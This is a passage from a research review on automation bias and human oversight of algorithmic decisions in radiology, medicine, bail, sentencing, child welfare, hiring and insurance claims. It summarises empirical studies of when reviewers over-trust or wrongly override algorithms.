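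The effect appears in ordinary clinical work too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of a Boston hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1 percent of what the 14 radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 images in one sitting, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but people would presumably try harder for apparently real patients than for an experiment, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the higher miss rate in the clinic.

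People are even more likely to miss very rare targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-screening game that the psychologists Mitroff and Biggs studied. Players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

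Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out how people search differently when targets are rare. People's ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed (*g* = 0.13, which could be chance), but they became much more reluctant to report a target (*g* = −1.80, where a negative value means more reluctance). Professional searchers didn't differ reliably from novices. The smaller studies reported the largest shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

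The targets in these experiments were tumours, weapons and shapes, so applying the result to an algorithm's errors is an extrapolation. If it applies, a reviewer who encounters fewer errors will need stronger evidence before overriding the algorithm, and will therefore catch a smaller share of its errors and wrongly override a smaller share of its correct outputs. That caution is partly sensible with a more accurate algorithm, but it does harm in cancer screening, where a missed error is far more harmful than a wrong override.

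The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right, probably because repeated confirmation that nothing was there teaches them to expect nothing. Workplaces seldom provide such feedback, and Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies that do may exaggerate the effect. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even shifted the other way, accepting more borderline items as the target became rarer. Bail judges get no such feedback on the defendants they jail, so they may be less prone to this problem than laboratory volunteers.

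Software can also lead people to stop searching early by showing them where to look. Many radiology programs mark suspicious parts of an image. According to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, earlier experiments found that people rely on these marks too much, especially when the marks are there from the start rather than appearing after a first decision. A radiologist who has examined the marked spot may feel finished with the image and miss a second tumour elsewhere.

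### How the output pulls the judgement

A reviewer who has looked at all the evidence can still misjudge it because of anchoring, in which a person's estimate stays too close to a figure they have already seen. A judge who would have put a defendant's risk at 30 percent from the file alone might settle on 50 percent after seeing a score that implies 70 percent. This differs from the problem often studied in *Does automation bias decision-making?* and the NASA work, which was whether people looked at the other instruments at all.

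*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) shows that false AI findings can change how readers rate scans. Nine readers rated 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with AI findings and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers gave these scans the lowest rating, "unremarkable", 63 percent of the time without the AI and 23 percent of the time with it. The figure fell from 60 to 47 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent for very experienced readers. Each group contributed only 30 ratings per condition, so the unchanged figure is weak evidence that experience protects readers from this effect.

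An older, better-known experiment found that it doesn't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions, in a training set, were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table's last column averages the two accuracy figures, weighted by the number of right and wrong suggestions.

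| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Accuracy over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right 70 percent of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. The inexperienced ones corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and replaced about a fifth of the right ones with wrong answers. They were also more likely than their colleagues to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

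The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated the 12 difficult ones unaided. The suggestions in the training set were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system just before it started to make errors on 30 percent of cases. The drop from about 80 percent to 20 is therefore a poor estimate of the damage an ordinary hospital system does, but better evidence of how rarely radiologists disagree with a suggestion they trust.

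People may not notice that an algorithm has influenced their judgement. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional airline pilots through simulated flights with planted automation failures, and some pilots later "remembered" warning signs that they had expected but that had never appeared. A reviewer with such a memory would honestly report having checked. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's assessment. When they changed the rating, they sometimes had a good reason, such as a finding they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, without any new evidence from the image.

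### Doctors using language models

A language model gives fluent reasons for its suggestions, which might make a wrong answer harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

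Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for doctors whose recommendations had planted errors in three of the six cases. Their first choice of diagnosis was right 90.5 percent of the time with sound advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group scored about 62 percent for reasoning on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so that average includes doctors who never looked at the flawed advice.

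The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it compares good advice with bad but can't show whether doctors would have done better with none. It does suggest that doctors remain vulnerable to bad advice after a short course in critical evaluation. The trial also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models probably make fewer errors of this kind, but if so, doctors have less reason to look for those that remain.

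### From the laboratory to experts at work

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of those nine used online workers, who are paid by the task, on questions they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Such participants may accept the algorithm's suggestions simply to finish sooner. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing tasks from their own field. The studies that did find bias among experts doing realistic tasks had much weaker evidence for it.

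Expertise and real stakes don't remove the problem. The radiologists in the Boston study missed more cancers when they believed they were reading real patients' scans than they did in the experiment. Telling some of the pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

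Clinical trials of AI have produced more favourable results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, compares the experiments with planted errors to a Swedish screening trial with more than 105,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. Cancers found between screenings were no more common. In a colonoscopy trial, AI support raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies, which can't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

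These results are compatible with poor oversight. The trials measured how well the whole procedure worked, and a procedure can find more cancers because the software is good, even if radiologists seldom correct it. Experiments with planted errors test whether reviewers correct the software, but they make errors far more common than in practice. Wrong suggestions made up 30 percent of the test cases in the mammography experiment and half of the cases for the doctors who received flawed advice from ChatGPT. The trials are therefore more useful to a hospital that wants to know how many patients its software harms. The experiments are more relevant to whether its doctors would catch a particular wrong output, though the results may be too optimistic, because reviewers who frequently see errors have more reason to stay alert.

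### When people trust the algorithm too little

Reviewers also reject good advice. Automation researchers call this disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. A radiologist whose software repeatedly marks healthy tissue learns to dismiss its marks, even when one correctly identifies a tumour.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provides a clear recent example of disuse. It compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. The first group scored 76 percent and the second 74, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors with GPT-4 missed most of the available improvement, and may have distrusted the model or not known how to question it well.

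Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study who had the "perfect" algorithm also rejected about 15 percent of its recommendations, even though they knew these had been right more than 99 percent of the time. Experienced recruiters gained less from this algorithm than inexperienced ones because they relied on it less, although the same independence helped them when the algorithm was weak.

Researchers disagree about whether people are harder on machines than on other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises findings on both sides, including one by Madhavan and Wiegmann that people penalise a machine expert more than a human one for the same error rate. It also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whichever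 label it had. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

These findings may conflict partly because of whose answer came first. In the experiments Berger and colleagues pooled, people had their own answer before the AI contradicted it, and they mostly kept it even when it was wrong. The mammography readers saw a suggestion before they rated each image, and they mostly followed it. In both cases, people may have anchored on the first answer available.

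## How well people choose when to override

In yes/no decisions, having a person review an algorithm's recommendations raises accuracy only if most of the reviewer's overrides are right. Laboratory researchers can count the right overrides because they know the answers, but courts can't, since nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem: the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Ignoring the missing outcomes would mislead, because judges release the people who look safer to them.

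### Sixty-two bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's software scored each defendant from one to six on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with the top score for new arrest, about 16 percent of defendants. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

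The law required these judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, so their decisions can be measured by the rate of such misconduct among the people they released. But a judge who releases more people takes more risks, so the researchers compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85 percent with the lowest risk scores. Judges who override only to release more or fewer people do exactly as well as the software on this test, and judges do worse only if they pick the wrong people to release.

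The estimate requires knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Cases reached the judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so their results approximate how that whole group behaves when free. The researchers extended the trend across judges to the point where a judge would release everyone.

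Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the software, an increase of about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the software, and 69 percent did worse than if they had picked people at random. The estimates suggest that the judges jailed safer people than they released. Of the defendants they released, 15.9 percent missed court or were rearrested before their case ended, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if the court had released everyone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

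The 69 percent figure is also imprecise, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent of judges to nearly all. The 90 percent figure is firmer and barely changed when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. It implies that about one judge in ten beat the software, though the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to one in five. Skill seems to vary among judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half.

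### What the better judges did differently

To see what distinguished the better judges, Angelova and colleagues classified judges as "low-skill" if they were at least 90 percent likely to be worse than the software, and as "high-skill" otherwise. The "high-skill" label is loose, since it would include a judge with an 80 percent chance of being worse than the software. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate about 1.5 percentage points below the software's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

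The two groups overrode the software about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only significant result among eight traits, so it may be due to chance.

High-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used information that the software lacked. The researchers built a model of each group's release habits, using only the facts available to the software. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the software. The high-skill judges outperformed the model of their habits, so whatever else they considered helped them. The low-skill judges did worse than their model.

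The records show some of the low-skill judges' mistakes. These judges were more reluctant than the high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, although these factors do predict misconduct. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, which requires guessing what a defendant can pay. High-skill judges more often imposed conditions such as drug treatment or supervision. In a survey, the low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

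Low-skill judges also overreacted to news about other defendants. After someone on pretrial release was arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. Low-skill judges seem to have treated the crime as evidence about the defendants in front of them.

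About a third of the judges released white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct at more similar rates than the software would have. Judges who were more accurate than the software also tended to be racially fairer than it, so the less accurate judges weren't giving up accuracy for fairness.

These judges had little chance to learn about the person in front of them. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked no questions. Judges with more information might make better overrides.

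### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Dane County, Wisconsin, holds fuller bail hearings, in which the defence lawyer may tell the judge about the defendant's job and family, and the prosecutor may add details of the arrest. There, Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score in a real criminal court (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that New Jersey judges use, for every case, but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The published results are interim and cover 1,891 first arrests.

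Seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards, and little effect on racial differences. It seemed to widen an existing gap between the sexes by making the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, though the evidence is only suggestive.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same trial to test whether the score made decisions more accurate. Because the trial was randomised, the cases with the score and those without it should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases more of these people when the score is available, the judge must also be setting needless bail for fewer of them. The researchers could therefore measure the change in both kinds of mistake without knowing what any particular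 detained person would have done. They found no significant improvement, and no sign that seeing the score made the judge better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

The researchers also estimated that if the court had followed the score automatically, it would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, especially for non-white defendants. They gave the same facts to Llama 3, an older language model, and it was also too harsh.

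This result may not contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies made different comparisons. In the Dane County cases that the judge decided without seeing the score, the score recommended cash bail 36.5 percent of the time and the judge set it 25.2 percent of the time. Most defendants stay out of trouble, so if every mistake counts the same, a lenient decision-maker will usually seem more accurate than a strict one, even if both are equally good at identifying risky defendants. Angelova and colleagues removed this advantage by holding the release rate constant. The Dane County judge may have been better than the score at identifying risky defendants, or may just have set a more sensible threshold.

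*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial of the same tool, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. They were much stricter than the score, as the table shows.

| Share of all cases in each group | Judge set cash bail, score favoured release | Judge released, score favoured stricter terms |
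|---|---|---|
| Dane County, judge without score | 9.4% | 20.7% |
| Dane County, judge with score | 7.4% | 17.1% |
| Utah, judge without score | 52.7% | 5.0% |
| Utah, judge with score | 46.1% | 5.6% |

In both places, seeing the score made judges about six percentage points more likely to follow its recommendations, though they still often disagreed with it. Utah judges released 18.3 percent of defendants without cash bail when they didn't see the score and 23.6 percent when they did. The more harmful one thinks cash bail is, the stronger the case for giving judges the score.

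Imai and colleagues also argue that a risk score gives a judge only part of the information needed to decide on bail, because it predicts what a defendant would do if released but not whether bail would change that. Some defendants would commit a crime if released but not if the judge set bail. Others would commit one either way, and for some, bail might make things worse. A judge is right to override a recommendation to set bail for the last two groups, however high their scores. A study that counts every new arrest after release as the judge's mistake will misclassify some of these overrides.

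### When a judge has other aims

Sentencing judges have aims besides preventing crime. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offences, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) first tested whether judges paid attention to the scores, by comparing defendants just on either side of the cutoff where the recommendation changed. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for an alternative to prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

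The researchers then compared sentences before and after the change with those for crimes it didn't cover. Judges had shifted prison time from low-scoring to high-scoring offenders, and the total for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. If the scores had helped judges identify risky people, reoffending should have fallen. The researchers found no robust evidence that it did, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

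Age explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they see young people as less to blame. After Virginia adopted the scores, young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older ones. It would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. Many of these overrides were bad predictions of reoffending, but they may have been the right sentences, since judges are allowed to consider how blameworthy an offender is. That reason doesn't justify the overrides by bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who were legally required to consider only risk.

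In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Their simulations suggest that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people. Someone who thinks young people deserve leniency could reasonably prefer the judges' overrides despite the extra incarceration.

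The effects on race are harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac's earlier paper found no change in racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, though the estimates couldn't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. In the courts that responded most to the scores, the gap between Black and white defendants widened, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient towards a white defendant than a Black defendant with the same high score.

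*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. An earlier draft (Albright 2023) reported that these recommendations also widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Judges can create a disparity by choosing when to follow a recommendation, even if it treats two people alike.

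Albright suggests that recommendations influence judges partly by changing the consequences judges face for their decisions. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who wouldn't have reoffended. A low score might therefore protect a judge from political criticism for being lenient. This could explain why sentences for sex offenders in Virginia fell on average, even though the state used the sex-offender score only to authorise longer sentences.

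Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little. These judges were probably considering blame as well as risk when they chose whether to override.

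In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on pretrial and sentencing tools and concludes that the tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. One would expect this if judges often decide for reasons of their own.

### Child-welfare workers who resisted wrong scores

Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better at choosing when to override an algorithm. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from its own records, for the risk that it would later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong values into the model, so some of the scores they saw were too high or too low.

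*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the ones the model should have produced. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) later found the same pattern. They also found that decisions had moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool, so workers were generally using the scores.

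The county workers had several advantages over the bail judges. They heard the caller's allegation, which the score didn't take into account. They could also look up the family in the county's records, so a worker who found a long history of reports had grounds to doubt a low score. They also had the authority to override it. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, by contrast, had only the application.

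The fault also produced errors that were unusually easy to catch, because the correct information was in the records. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor prediction for a particular child, and nothing in the records would then contradict it. The fault provides little evidence about whether workers would notice that kind of error. It also doesn't show that their overrides kept children safer, because the researchers compared the displayed scores with the correct scores and not with what happened to the children.

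*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) draws on four years of decisions at the same hotline and on interviews with the workers. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers said they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

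Fogliato and De-Arteaga found that introducing the tool didn't change disparities compared with the period before it. The two findings are consistent if workers removed most of the extra disparity that full automation would have caused but left the disparity that already existed. A smaller disparity also doesn't mean that decisions were more accurate, and Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were less clear. Some of the families that workers chose not to investigate may have needed help.

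### Hiring and lending

Discrimination is harder to spot than a wrong score, because it may be visible only across many decisions. An employer who sees an algorithm rank one man above one woman can't tell whether the algorithm is biased or the man is better qualified.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. The 1,411 participants, who worked in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany, judged 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. They received either no AI advice, advice from an AI designed to be fair, or advice from one that discriminated. According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but didn't remove the influence of their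 own biases.

The researchers found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants were equally reluctant to take the AI's advice whether or not it was fair, so their overrides did not target the discriminatory recommendations. Berger and colleagues found a similar general reluctance in the experiments they pooled. Getting these reviewers to trust the AI less would have led them to reject more fair advice as well. Professionals also often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

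*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an experiment at the University of Washington, found much more deference. Its 528 participants chose candidates for 16 occupations from CVs that signalled race through names and memberships. People who worked without AI, or with an unbiased AI, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one race, people also favoured it, up to 90 percent of the time. They sometimes did so even when they thought the recommendations were poor. People who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype.

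These participants followed a biased algorithm's advice even though they showed no racial preference of their own. The circularity argument would lead one to expect this of biased people. However, the researchers had matched the CVs for quality, so participants had little reason to prefer one candidate to another, and the AI's advice may have worked as a tie-breaker. Recruiters with strong views about the candidates might have resisted it more.

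*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of real recruiting, is more favourable to human review. It covers 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software suggested 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the suggestions before doing their own search, or skip them. The portal hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, and the researchers worked out gender from earlier profiles and first names.

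They compared the rate at which women in the database made the final list with the rate for men. In the table below, 100 percent means the two rates are equal. The first row is hypothetical and assumes that the portal automatically contacted the software's top suggestions.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 70% |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 81% |
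| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions first | 85% |
| – the candidates they took from the suggestions | 79% |
| – the candidates they found in their own search afterwards | 88% |

The group that recruiters picked from the software's suggestions was more balanced than the software's top choices, and recruiters improved the balance further by searching for candidates themselves. A judge who can only accept or reject a recommendation can't take that second step. This suggests that the form of the task matters, because people who can't identify a biased recommendation can still dilute its effect by adding their own candidates.

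Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts". But recruiters chose when to use the software, partly according to the job's difficulty and industry, so another possible explanation is that those vacancies were easier to fill with a balanced group. The comparison between the software's suggestions and what recruiters took from them is less open to this objection. None of the figures measure whether the recruiters picked better candidates, and a balanced total can hide imbalances within job categories. Men were overrepresented in 85 percent of the categories, including some, such as nursing and childcare, that mostly attract women.

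### Should people commit to deferring?

Himmelreich (2026), a philosopher at Syracuse University, argues in the talk *Humans Out of the Loop* that in some situations people should give up the power to override an AI. The argument starts from the claim that people often mistake difficult cases for easy ones, an error of metacognition, or judgement of one's own thinking. They see little need for advice when a case seems easy, so they are least likely to follow the AI in the cases where its advice would help most.

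Being more careful won't solve this problem, because people decide when to be careful by how difficult a case seems. The remedy has to come before they see the case, so decision-makers who know they have this weakness should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. Himmelreich compares this to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast before his ship reached the Sirens, and argues that if decision-makers won't make the commitment, third parties may make it for them.

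The bail study supports this conclusion for most judges, but it doesn't test the premise because nobody asked the judges which cases they found difficult. If every judge had kept the same release rate but let the software choose whom to release, the misconduct rate would have been 2.4 percentage points lower on average. That average includes the judges who chose better than the software, so the court as a whole would still gain from requiring every judge to follow the software's choices.

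Letting only the good judges override the algorithm would be better, but a court would struggle to identify them. Angelova and colleagues say that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to be reliable, even with more than three years of data. A court could also try to teach the other judges to use information as the best ones do. Nobody has shown that this works for bail, so for now the possibility of better judges is a weak argument for letting current judges override the algorithm.

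In the Dane County trial, a judge who promised to follow every recommendation would have set more unnecessary bail, because the score's threshold was stricter than the judge's. This is a reason not to adopt the software's threshold, but not necessarily a reason to distrust its ranking of defendants. A judge could decide what share of defendants to release, which is a choice about values, and use the software's predictions only to determine which ones.

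In sentencing, values and predictions are harder to separate. The Virginia score rates young defendants as more dangerous, while judges treat youth as a reason for mercy, so a commitment to follow the score would settle a dispute about how to punish young people. A legislature might have the authority to settle it, but a court administrator or software vendor shouldn't do so on the grounds of correcting judges' predictions. The commitment might also conflict with the law, since *State v. Loomis* allowed risk scores on the understanding that judges could reject them.

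The best argument against a commitment without exceptions comes from Allegheny County. If the hotline's workers had committed to following the score, they would have had to act on the wrong numbers that the fault produced. Himmelreich could reply that people should defer except when something has clearly gone wrong. But if people are bad at recognising difficult cases, they may also be bad at recognising exceptions, and a judge shaken by a recent murder might treat every defendant as an exception. The exceptions would have to rest on facts that someone else can check, such as a criminal record that belongs to another person or a family history missing from the score, and not on a worker's feeling that a case is unusual.

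## Time, authority, blame and skill in the workplace

A caseworker who suspects that a score is wrong still needs time to check it, authority to reject it and a reason to bother. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person overseeing an AI system can reliably reduce its risks only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | What can take it away |
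|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the system or its effects | A stop button that doesn't work, or a chance to override that lasts a split second |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it | Having only a few seconds to respond to a warning |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Exhaustion, or work so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
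| Fitting intentions | The aim of reducing risk, with due weight for other interests | A second duty that conflicts with that aim |

Assisted decision-makers are especially likely to have conflicting duties, because they also have their own work to do. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and must also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the manager can't fully do both.

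The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, not an experiment. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, so an employer can't use the conditions to work out how many minutes to allow for each case. But by these conditions, an institution proves little by pointing out that its staff may override the software, because formal permission secures at most the first one. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An employer who takes away a reviewer's time or power therefore has much less justification for blaming that reviewer.

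### How many minutes each case gets

Suppose a caseworker has seven hours a day for 60 cases, or seven minutes per case, and a proper check of the software's output takes 20 minutes. The caseworker can check 21 cases and has to approve the other 39 unread. If a proper check catches half of the errors, and the caseworker can't tell beforehand which outputs are doubtful, they catch 17.5 percent of the day's errors. The table shows how this percentage changes with the length of the check.

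| Minutes per proper check | Cases checked, out of 60 | Detection rate if a check catches half of the errors | Detection rate if a check catches every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60 | 50% | 100% |
| 14 | 30 | 25% | 50% |
| 20 | 21 | 17.5% | 35% |
| 30 | 14 | about 12% | about 23% |

Training the caseworker has limited benefit, because even someone who catches every error in a 20-minute check would miss the 65 percent of the day's errors that are in cases they have no time to check. Checking all 60 cases properly would take nearly three caseworkers and use up much of the staff time the software saves. If staff used to need 25 minutes to decide a case, a 20-minute check saves only five minutes, so most of the time saved comes from cases that nobody checks. Sterz and colleagues suggest using a tool to select the outputs that need review. This would reduce the caseworker's workload, provided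 the tool doesn't miss the errors.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for staff to accept the software's output. On this view, telling staff to be more careful won't achieve much while their employer measures them on speed.

An extreme case of hurried review comes from the American health insurer Cigna, which ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023. An algorithm in Cigna's PXDX system compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepts for it. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna sent the mismatches to doctors it employs as medical directors. Former employees said that these doctors signed the rejections in batches without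 opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that it took 10 seconds to do 50.

According to company records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared. One director rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

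Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. A former executive doubted that the system was meant to speed up payment, because Cigna had been paying all these claims before it introduced the system. The Hospitalist reported that two members of Cigna health plans then sued the company in California, accusing it of failing to review claims thoroughly and fairly.

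The records don't show how many of the denials were wrong, and a list of this kind could be right about most claims. Appeals wouldn't reveal the error rate either, because Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna rejected his claim for a $350 blood test as not medically necessary. The test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection, saying that van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer read the file and found the test justified.

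A doctor can improve on such a list only by knowing something about the patient that the list leaves out. If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors had no access to that knowledge when they signed, however well qualified they were. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, defended it by saying that reviewing each rejection by hand would be inefficient and require many more doctors. That may be a reason to let software reject cheap claims, but it doesn't explain what the doctor's signature adds beyond evidence that a doctor was involved.

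### Why Polish clerks rarely changed a classification

Poland's job centres gave their staff somewhat more time than this and an explicit right to disagree. From 2014 to 2019 they used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes the process. The software took eight facts, such as age and education, from existing records. A clerk interviewed the person and filled in answers to 16 more questions. The software turned the answers into points and proposed a group, which the clerk could accept or change. It placed about a third of people in the lowest group, for whom most job centres had almost nothing to offer.

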